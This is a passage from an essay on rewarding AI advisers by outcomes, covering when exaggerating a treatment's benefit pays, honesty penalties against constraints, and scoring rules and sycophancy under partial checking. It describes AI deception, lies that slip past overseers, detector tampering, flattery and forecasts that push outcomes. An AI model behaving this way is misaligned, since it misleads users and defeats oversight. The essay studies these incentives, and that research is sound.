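The 40 patients who would accept the treatment only if its benefit were exaggerated may have good reasons to refuse it. If side effects and inconvenience impose a burden of 0.4 on each of them, that outweighs their average health gain of 0.3. The exaggeration then lowers the average outcome for all 100 patients by 0.04, but the health measure shows a gain of 0.12 because it omits the burden. A fuller measure would reveal the loss. If the burden is only 0.1, however, the exaggeration raises the average by 0.08 even when the burden is included.

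Patients might also penalize the lie in their ratings. The treatment fails for 63 of the 90 people who take it after the exaggeration. If each of them learns that the adviser lied and lowers their rating by more than about 0.19, honest advice scores higher, assuming that nobody resents it. But most of them may never find out, because a patient who heard "8 in 10" and got no benefit can easily believe they were among the 2 in 10 the treatment doesn't help.

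### Honesty as a penalty and as a constraint

A developer can respond by subtracting a penalty for deception from the reward, or by making honesty a constraint, so that training optimizes the result over honest messages only. Kazeev and Phan argue for the constraint. In their scheme, the objective is to solve the user's problem within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. If no acceptable answer exists, the system can refuse.

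The same invented numbers show the difference, assuming for now that the developer detects every lie.

| Rule | Honest advice | Exaggeration | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health outcome only | 0.15 | 0.27 | Exaggeration |
| Penalty of 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 | Exaggeration |
| Penalty of 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.07 | Honesty |
| Penalty of 0.20, each patient helped counts as 10 | 1.50 | 2.50 | Exaggeration |
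| Honesty constraint | 0.15 | Not allowed | Honesty |

A penalty deters lying only if it exceeds what the lie gains, so one that keeps advice honest about minor complaints can fail for a life-saving treatment. The courtroom penalty has the same weakness. A prosecutor could gain as much as 0.9 with the stubborn juror, so using false information would still increase the net reward if it added more than 0.3 to the gain. Wei and colleagues define aligned persuasion as a constraint, the greatest possible belief shift at an acceptable level of alignment, but they added a penalty to the reward instead.

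The constraint also means that 12 people in every 100 miss a benefit that the lie would have given them. Someone who judges actions only by their results may find that hard to accept. Kazeev and Phan accept it, and hold that no benefit can justify a deception. They allow some compromise over how strictly to apply the standard, since people would abandon an assistant that scolded them for wanting a sales pitch. Their assistant would write the pitch but wouldn't invent a customer's testimonial.

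Training can enforce a constraint against lying only when somebody detects the lie. Suppose an overseer gives a score of 0 to every message it recognises as a lie, and recognises 40% of them. The exaggeration then scores an average of 0.6 × 0.27 = 0.162, still more than honesty does. The overseer has to catch more than about 44% of the lies to make honesty the better policy. That threshold stays the same if each patient helped counts as 10, because the scores for honesty and for an undetected lie grow by the same factor. A fixed penalty would deter less as the scores grew. But an adviser could also learn to write lies that the overseer misses, much as the apple-collecting agent learned to tamper without setting off its detector.

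Measuring what the listener comes to believe might catch more deception. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares a listener's beliefs with the facts before and after a conversation. This measure can therefore detect when someone creates a false impression without saying anything false. It matched human judgements of deception better than four alternatives, with a correlation of 0.79.

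In the house-viewing task, a Llama model trained to reduce this measure of deception scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard version. The seller's task score was 0.40 instead of 0.53, though scores varied so widely between conversations that the effect on task performance is uncertain. Another version, trained to imitate filtered conversations, scored 0.25 for deception and 0.52 on the task, so some of the standard model's deception apparently helped the seller little.

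Kazeev and Phan would let an adviser choose its framing and emphasis and decide when to reveal information, as an honest clinician does, but they count strategically incomplete answers as dishonest. The line between the two is unclear. For example, a clinician could describe a treatment's successes at length and mention its failures in half a sentence. Asking patients afterwards how likely they think the treatment is to work would show whether the emphasis had misled them.

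### When the lie stops paying

The beneficial lie may reduce patients' trust in the adviser. Suppose patients return regularly, each time about a new treatment that helps 30% of those who take it. If the adviser exaggerates at the first visit and patients find out, only 20% follow its advice from then on. An honest adviser earns 0.15 at every visit, while the one that lied earns 0.27 at the first visit and 0.06 at each later one.

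| Visits | Honest advice | Exaggeration at the first visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

Honesty earns more than lying when the reward covers three visits, but not when it covers only one or two. This gives defenders of outcome rewards another reason to use long horizons. But the correction depends on patients finding out about the lie, and they can learn little from one failed treatment. Even at the true success rate, about one patient in three would have three failures in a row. The correction also depends on the loss reaching the adviser that caused it. If patients respond by distrusting all chatbots, part of the loss falls on other developers and isn't counted in the liar's reward.

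Patients may also discount what they hear. If they know that the adviser says "8 in 10" about every treatment, they learn nothing from the claim, and it need not persuade 90 of them. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study seemed to discount flattery in this way. The experiments on deception mostly excluded this possibility. Wei and colleagues' juror was told to treat the evidence as true, and Abdulhai and colleagues model a listener who takes almost every stated fact at face value. Discounting isn't a complete defence, though, because patients who ignore exaggerated claims may also ignore an accurate "8 in 10" about a better treatment.

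Honest advice can also become more persuasive. An adviser could explain that no other treatment does better than 30%, help the patient plan around the side effects, or suggest trying it for a month. If such advice got 75 patients in 100 to take the treatment, its average benefit would be 0.225. Lying would then raise the average benefit by only 0.045, so a much smaller penalty would be enough to deter it.

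The best evidence that persuasion doesn't require deliberate lies comes from three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models argue for political positions, then checked the accuracy of their claims. In one test, a reward model picked the reply it predicted would change the person's mind most. This made open-weight models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The most persuasive prompt told models to focus on facts and evidence. Under that prompt, 62% of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

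The falsehoods in these results may have been a by-product of making many claims, rather than what made the models persuasive. A model told to use fabricated information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Conversations with more factual claims persuaded people more, and after adjusting for the total number of claims, there was no sign that false ones helped.

This weakens the assumption that lying is the most effective way to influence people, at least about politics. The treatment case is less favourable to honesty because the patient's decision may depend on one number, and the true number is disappointing. A model also has to find the honest approach before training can reinforce it. Wei and colleagues' penalised models had trouble finding it on their own, and examples from a stronger model helped.

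### Training for long-term well-being

In *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want developers to reward later results without becoming paternalistic. They propose that every provider offer at least one widely accessible mode that users can choose for help with relationships, habits and difficult decisions. Training for this mode would reward outcomes such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals. Ordinary preference training would remain for tasks like coding and summarising.

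In one example, a person keeps asking an assistant about ambiguous signals from a possible partner. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply on any one evening, but repeating it for weeks can keep the person from facing the situation. Rating each reply separately would never show this harm.

Anderson and colleagues suggest several ways to get a longer-term signal. The cheapest scores each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as offering emotional support without endorsing the user's interpretation. A more expensive method trains a model to predict from the early part of a conversation how it will turn out. The most expensive compares whole conversations by their results, using surveys days or weeks later. Anderson and colleagues would use these surveys first for evaluation, and for training only once researchers had validated them.

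Anderson and colleagues rely mainly on user choice to protect against paternalism. A person could ask the assistant to carry out requests, help think problems through, or challenge them as a coach would. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly give its reasons, and the user could overrule it or change its role. They admit that defaults and labels can still steer people, and want independent checks on both.

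These measures deal well with open pressure, because a patient who picks the coach has agreed to some pushing and can tell it to stop. They do much less about the exaggerated success rate, because "It helps 8 people in 10" is itself a brief reason, and a patient who believes it has no cause to overrule the advice.

Anderson and colleagues therefore also need a rule about honesty, and their proposal combines both kinds. They make truthfulness a separate training target alongside helpfulness and support, with weights that change with the context and the user's chosen role. A weight works like a penalty, so a large enough gain in well-being could outweigh a loss of truthfulness. They also want explicit limits on manipulation, which sound more like a constraint. Their coach could still exaggerate if those limits don't cover a false statistic told for the patient's benefit.

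Follow-up questions about regret may miss the exaggeration, because patients whom the treatment helped may report no regret and those it didn't help may blame bad luck. A survey could also ask what chance of success patients expected when they decided. Answers close to 80% would reveal the exaggeration, even among patients glad they took the treatment.

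## What economics says about paying an adviser by results

People who hire a human expert also have to decide what to reward. Economists and computer scientists have worked out when paying by results makes the expert honest. It depends on whose gain determines the payment and which outcomes become known.

### A share of the gain

In the simplest scheme, the adviser gets a fixed share of whatever the client gains. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. It could offer an expert a percentage of the profit and ask which to invest in. Suppose the expert expects solar to earn $300,000 and wind $500,000. With a 2% share, the expert expects $6,000 from recommending solar and $10,000 from recommending wind.

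If an option *a* brings the client an average gain of U(a), an adviser paid a share *c* of the gain expects to earn c · U(a). Because *c* is positive and the same for every option, the adviser earns most by recommending the client's best option. The client can therefore follow the advice every time without understanding the energy market or checking the adviser's reasoning.

The share has to outweigh anything else the adviser stands to gain. If a solar manufacturer pays the adviser a $5,000 commission, recommending solar is worth $11,000 to the adviser, and the company gets bad advice. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes compensating experts who have a stake in the client's decision when the client chooses an option they like less. Here the company could pay the adviser an extra $5,000 if it chooses wind, but it would have to know about the commission.

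This scheme also assumes that the client follows the recommendation. The patients in the treatment example could refuse, which gave their adviser a reason to exaggerate. Another assumption is that the expert can affect the profit only through the client's choice, and so can't change what the client wants or falsify the accounts.

### When interests differ

Economists call messages cheap talk when they cost nothing to send and the listener can't verify them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the best-known model. A sender knows a number that matters to both sides and sends a message to a receiver, who then acts. The model's predictions are its equilibria, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

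Suppose the right amount for a buyer to spend on a television is equally likely to be anything from $1,000 to $2,000, and the adviser knows the amount but the buyer doesn't. The buyer wants to spend exactly that amount, while the adviser wants the buyer to spend $100 more. Each one's loss is the square of the gap between what the buyer spends and what they want the buyer to spend, so large gaps matter much more than small ones. If the buyer believed every figure, the adviser would add $100 to the true one. If the buyer knew this and subtracted $100, the adviser would add $200 instead, and no exact figure would remain believable.

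The buyer can still believe the adviser if the message is vaguer. The adviser says "a basic set" if the right amount is below $1,300 and "a good set" if it is above. The buyer then spends the middle of the indicated range, $1,150 or $1,650. When the right amount is exactly $1,300, the adviser would like the buyer to spend $1,400, which is $250 from either figure, so the adviser gains nothing by switching messages. Crawford and Sobel show that in every equilibrium the sender reveals only which interval contains the truth. In this example, a $100 difference in interests allows at most two intervals. If the difference is $250 or more, the adviser can't convey any information.

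An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture describes two extreme cases. If an adviser and client want the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which the adviser reveals everything. If one's gain is always the other's loss, the adviser's messages are worthless. This supports rewarding an adviser for the client's results instead of for sales, since that reward brings their interests closer together.

The buyer in this model gets less detailed advice but isn't fooled, because the buyer knows the adviser's bias and allows for it. The trusting juror in the courtroom experiment didn't allow for bias.

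### Scoring a forecast

A client may want a probability instead of a recommendation. A scoring rule gives such a forecast a score based on what actually happens. The rule is proper if an honest forecast gets the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score.

The squared-error score, also known as the Brier score, is a common example. If a forecaster announces the probability *p*, the loss is (p − y)², where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecaster believes that the true probability is *q*, then

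Expected loss = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term measures how unpredictable the event is. It is largest when *q* is one half and zero when the outcome is certain. The forecaster can't change it, so they minimize their expected loss by announcing *p* = *q*, which makes the first term zero. Someone who believes there is a 70% chance of rain expects a loss of 0.21 from saying 70% and 0.25 from saying 90%.

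This argument holds only if *q* stays the same whatever the forecaster announces. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and that McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956.

### Forecasts that change the event

Advice often breaks that assumption. Suppose an adviser tells patients how likely they are to finish a course of physiotherapy, and an encouraging forecast makes them more likely to finish. If the adviser announces *p*, the real probability becomes 0.2 + 0.6*p*. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after the patient has heard it. Here that requires *p* = 0.2 + 0.6*p*, so the only self-consistent forecast is 0.5.

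| Announced probability | Real probability | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The expected loss is 0.20 + 0.20p(1 − p), so the only accurate forecast has the worst expected score. The adviser does better by announcing 0 or 1, because this makes the outcome more predictable, which lowers the expected loss by more than the forecast's extra error raises it. The expected score is the same whether the adviser discourages patients, so that 20% finish, or encourages them, so that 80% do. A reward for accuracy therefore gives the adviser a reason to push patients in one direction or the other, but no reason to prefer the direction that helps them.

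Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that for every strictly proper score, not just squared error, there are cases with exactly one self-consistent forecast in which some other forecast scores better. If forecasts affect events in a smooth but otherwise random way, a forecast between the extremes is almost never both self-consistent and best-scoring. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the probabilities it led to.

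A different score can reduce the problem. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scores that bring the highest-scoring forecast as close to the truth as the designer likes. But under these scores the penalty for the same error is vastly larger at some probabilities than at others, and with three or more outcomes no proper score can give the same guarantee. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that strictly proper scores fail to deter manipulation, and constructs a simple class of scores that does deter it in a model with audits.

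Even a forecaster guaranteed to be accurate would have some power over the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI forecasting a bank run, where readers withdraw their money if they expect one. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove correct if published. Their expected squared-error losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so a forecaster choosing by expected loss would be indifferent between 10%, where the bank probably survives, and 90%, where it probably fails.

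Boeken and colleagues suggest asking for conditional forecasts. A prediction of many Covid cases may lead a government to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases, so there may be no single forecast that would turn out right. A conditional forecast, such as "many cases without distancing, few with it", can be right whatever the government does. A correct one is sure to exist if the forecast affects cases only through the government's decision, but Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can still fail to reward it, because the forecaster can influence which condition comes about and so which half of the forecast can be tested.

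### Forecasts that guide a choice

A client choosing between options has this problem, because only the chosen option produces an outcome. Suppose treatment A works for 60% of patients and treatment B for 10%, and the client takes whichever has the higher forecast. Under the squared-error score, an honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.24 if the client takes A and 0.09 if the client takes B. The adviser can therefore do better by saying that A works for 5% of patients and B for 10%. The client then takes B, and the adviser is scored on the accurate forecast for B while the false one for A goes untested.

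An adviser scored on accuracy prefers a predictable option to a better, riskier one. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer give an extreme case in which the best option could lead to many equally likely outcomes, so the adviser recommends one that is certain to turn out badly.

Paying forecasters for improving on earlier forecasts doesn't solve this. In an example from Chen and colleagues, earlier experts put the chance of profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert believes solar's chance is only 1/3 and agrees about wind. Honest forecasts would lead the company to choose wind, and the expert would earn nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert instead says wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. The expert then expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast, but the company has made the worse investment.

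Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) reports their proof that if the client always chooses by a fixed rule, no score can make honesty about every option strictly best. For a client who picks the option most likely to succeed, Othman and Sandholm found a score with a weaker guarantee. It leads the client to the best option and rewards an honest forecast for it, but the adviser may still misstate the chances of the others. If p is the forecast chance that the chosen option succeeds, the score pays 2p − p² for a success and −p² for a failure, which is the same as paying 1 for a success and subtracting the squared error of the forecast in either case.

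| Expected score for an honest forecast | Client takes A (works for 60%) | Client takes B (works for 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Accuracy plus 1 for a success | 0.36 | 0.01 |

The payment for success reverses the adviser's preference. Othman and Sandholm also proved that no symmetric score, one that treats success and failure alike, gives even this weaker guarantee. The reward therefore has to include something like this payment, which reflects the client's gain.

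A client can get honest forecasts for every option by choosing partly at random. Chen and colleagues prove that every option must have some chance of being taken, and that dividing each option's score by its chance restores the incentive to be honest. If the client takes A 95% of the time and B 5% of the time, a loss of 0.09 on B counts as 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 whenever the client takes B. The loss still averages 0.09, as if the client had tested both treatments, so the adviser gains nothing by steering the choice.

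Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students won't neglect any question if each might be marked and those less likely to be marked count for more. But the client has to be willing to take an option that looks worse. In the example, one patient in twenty would get a treatment that works for 10% of people even though one that works for 60% is available.

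*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a method that doesn't require the client to choose at random. At least two forecasters compete for a fixed total score. Steering the client towards a predictable option makes forecasting easier for all of them, so none gains an advantage. In equilibrium, the client always gets the best option. This guarantee depends on competition, so it wouldn't hold if the forecasters cooperated.

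Sometimes a client can work out how every option would have turned out. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a score that compares a recommendation with an outside fact and applies whether or not the client follows the advice. The television shop is one such case, because the specifications and prices show how well each set would have suited the buyer. Oracle hindsight relies on the same kind of information. Nobody can look up how a rejected career or pension would have turned out.

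### What the payment leaves out

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that when the client always follows a single recommendation, every payment that works amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the client's project, on terms that don't depend on which option the adviser recommends.

Othman and Sandholm's score can be read as letting the adviser buy shares, or fractions of shares, that each pay $1 if the treatment works. The price starts at zero and rises steadily, by 50 cents per share bought. An adviser who expects a 60% chance of success buys until the price reaches 60 cents, ending up with 1.2 shares costing $0.36 in total. The purchase reveals the adviser's forecast, and owning the shares gives the adviser a reason to recommend the treatment most likely to work.

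The same work shows that a payment rule that always secures the best recommendation can give the adviser a strict incentive to be honest about only one other thing, the client's expected benefit from following it. Suppose a client cares only about the average return, and the recommended fund has an average gain of $1,000. The adviser may know whether that means a certain $1,000 or an even chance of nothing and $2,000, but no such rule can give the adviser a strict incentive to say which. A bonus for describing the risk correctly would encourage the adviser to recommend funds whose risks are easy to describe.

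The adviser has no incentive to lie about the risk either. The payment leaves them indifferent, so any small outside interest could determine what they say. An outcome reward can therefore produce good recommendations without rewarding honest explanations of them. If the client dislikes risk, the measure of benefit can include that dislike, but the adviser then has a strict incentive to be honest only about the average of this new measure.

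### When users check only some answers

These payments also depend on somebody seeing how the chosen option turned out, but people often take a chatbot's answer without checking it. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, December 2026) models this with a company that wants its chatbot to look reliable and users who check some of its answers.

The company advertises its chatbot's accuracy, perhaps on mathematics tests, but the chatbot may be less accurate on a particular user's topic, and the user doesn't know whether it is. The company decides in advance how a less accurate chatbot turns its best estimate into an answer, and tries to make the user as confident as possible that the chatbot is as good as advertised. The company gets no reward for agreement and faces no direct penalty when users check.

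Suppose a user expects a television to last 8 years and the chatbot's evidence suggests 12. A sensible estimate lies between the two, and closer to 12 if the evidence is reliable. The honest answer is 11.9 years for an accurate chatbot whose evidence should be given a weight of 0.97, and 9.2 years for a less accurate one whose evidence should be given a weight of 0.30. Cheng and Reshidi call an answer exaggerated if it is further from the user's expectation than the honest answer, and sycophantic if it is closer.

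The company wants to minimise

Loss = D(Q ‖ P) + D₀ · E[α] + E[α(Y − T)²] / (2v)

Q is the distribution of the chatbot's answers, P is the distribution an accurate chatbot would give, and D measures how far apart they are. α is the chance that the user checks an answer. T is the chatbot's best estimate, Y is the answer it gives, and E is an average. D₀ is what a check costs the company even when the chatbot is honest, because a less accurate chatbot's answers tend to be further from the truth. The last term is the extra cost of distorting the answer, which is greater when *v*, the uncertainty an accurate chatbot would still have, is small.

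An accurate chatbot's estimates differ more from what users expect, so a less accurate one can look better by exaggerating how much its own estimates differ. By Theorem 1, if users check every answer at the same rate, the company's best policy is to multiply the difference between each estimate and the user's expectation by the same factor. More checking reduces this factor, but it always stays above 1.

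| Share of answers checked | Exaggeration factor | Answer when the honest one is 9.2 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 10.2 |
| A quarter | 1.19 | 9.4 |
| All | 1.06 | 9.3 |

An adviser will still exaggerate a little even if users check all of its advice. The penalty when a user checks grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the gain from looking bolder grows in proportion to it, so the gain is larger than the penalty when the exaggeration is very small.

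Users may instead accept an answer that matches what they expected and check one that surprises them. Any check hurts the less accurate chatbot, so the company has more reason to give answers near the user's expectation. By Theorem 2, if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, every best policy is sycophantic for some estimates. By Theorem 3, for any given range where checking rises with surprise, a high enough advertised accuracy makes the chatbot sycophantic throughout that range. With the accuracy figures above and a checking rate that rises from zero to a quarter, the chatbot shifts about 85% of its estimates towards the user's view and exaggerates the rest.

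Cheng and Reshidi also prove that honest reporting is never the best policy, whatever the pattern of checking. But they assume unusually well-informed users, who know the company's reporting policy, though not which chatbot they have, and draw correct statistical conclusions from every answer. They also assume that a check reveals the exact truth, that checking habits are fixed, and that all the uncertainties follow bell curves. They defend the assumption that the company commits to a policy in advance, since a company does set its model's habits during training. The assumptions that users know those habits and treat a bold answer as a sign of accuracy are less plausible, and the prediction that companies will exaggerate depends on both.

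### From hired experts to trained models

The comparisons of expected scores apply most directly to trained advisers. If announcing 1 scores better than announcing 0.5, training tends to favour it whether or not the model plans. The same is true of the fixed share, the preference for predictable options and the correction for random choices. Chen and Kash assume an expert who is indifferent to risk and cares only about the score. This assumption fits ordinary training better than it fits many people, because training usually optimises the average reward. Immediate ratings, if they are also part of the reward, act like the solar manufacturer's commission.

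Training may still fail to find the best-scoring behaviour. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) trained simulated forecasters in a market where the client always took the option with the best forecast. Most learned to report much as they would have if the client chose at random, in which case honest forecasts score best. Others learned to understate some options, much as Othman and Sandholm's analysis predicts. Simple learning agents can therefore discover this manipulation without understanding the market, but most of these didn't, despite the incentive.

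The training method also affects whether a forecaster is rewarded for influencing outcomes, even when the methods use the same squared-error score. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a forecaster can reach self-consistent forecasts if each update treats the observed outcomes as fixed. In the physiotherapy example, when a model starts by announcing 0.9, 74% of patients finish. After fitting to that result, it announces 0.74, and 64.4% finish. With further updates, its forecasts approach 0.5. Reinforcement learning that credits the model for its effect on patients would instead push the forecast from 0.9 towards 1.

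If users check some kinds of answers more than others, training can favour flattery even when the company doesn't care about its reputation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that answers agreeing with the user are wrong 40% of the time and answers disagreeing are wrong 20% of the time. Users check 10% of the agreeing answers and 50% of the disagreeing ones, and the model loses 1 point for each error they catch. It then loses an average of 0.04 points per agreeing answer and 0.10 per disagreeing answer, so training favours the answers that are wrong twice as often. Dividing each penalty by the chance of a check, as Chen and colleagues do for choices, changes the average losses to 0.40 and 0.20. A developer can do this only if it knows the checking rates and users check at least some answers of each kind.

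Crawford and Sobel's result depends much more on strategic behaviour. Their adviser is vague because the buyer knows about the bias and would discount an exact figure. A model trained on simulated buyers who believe exact figures has no such reason, and will earn more by adding the $100.
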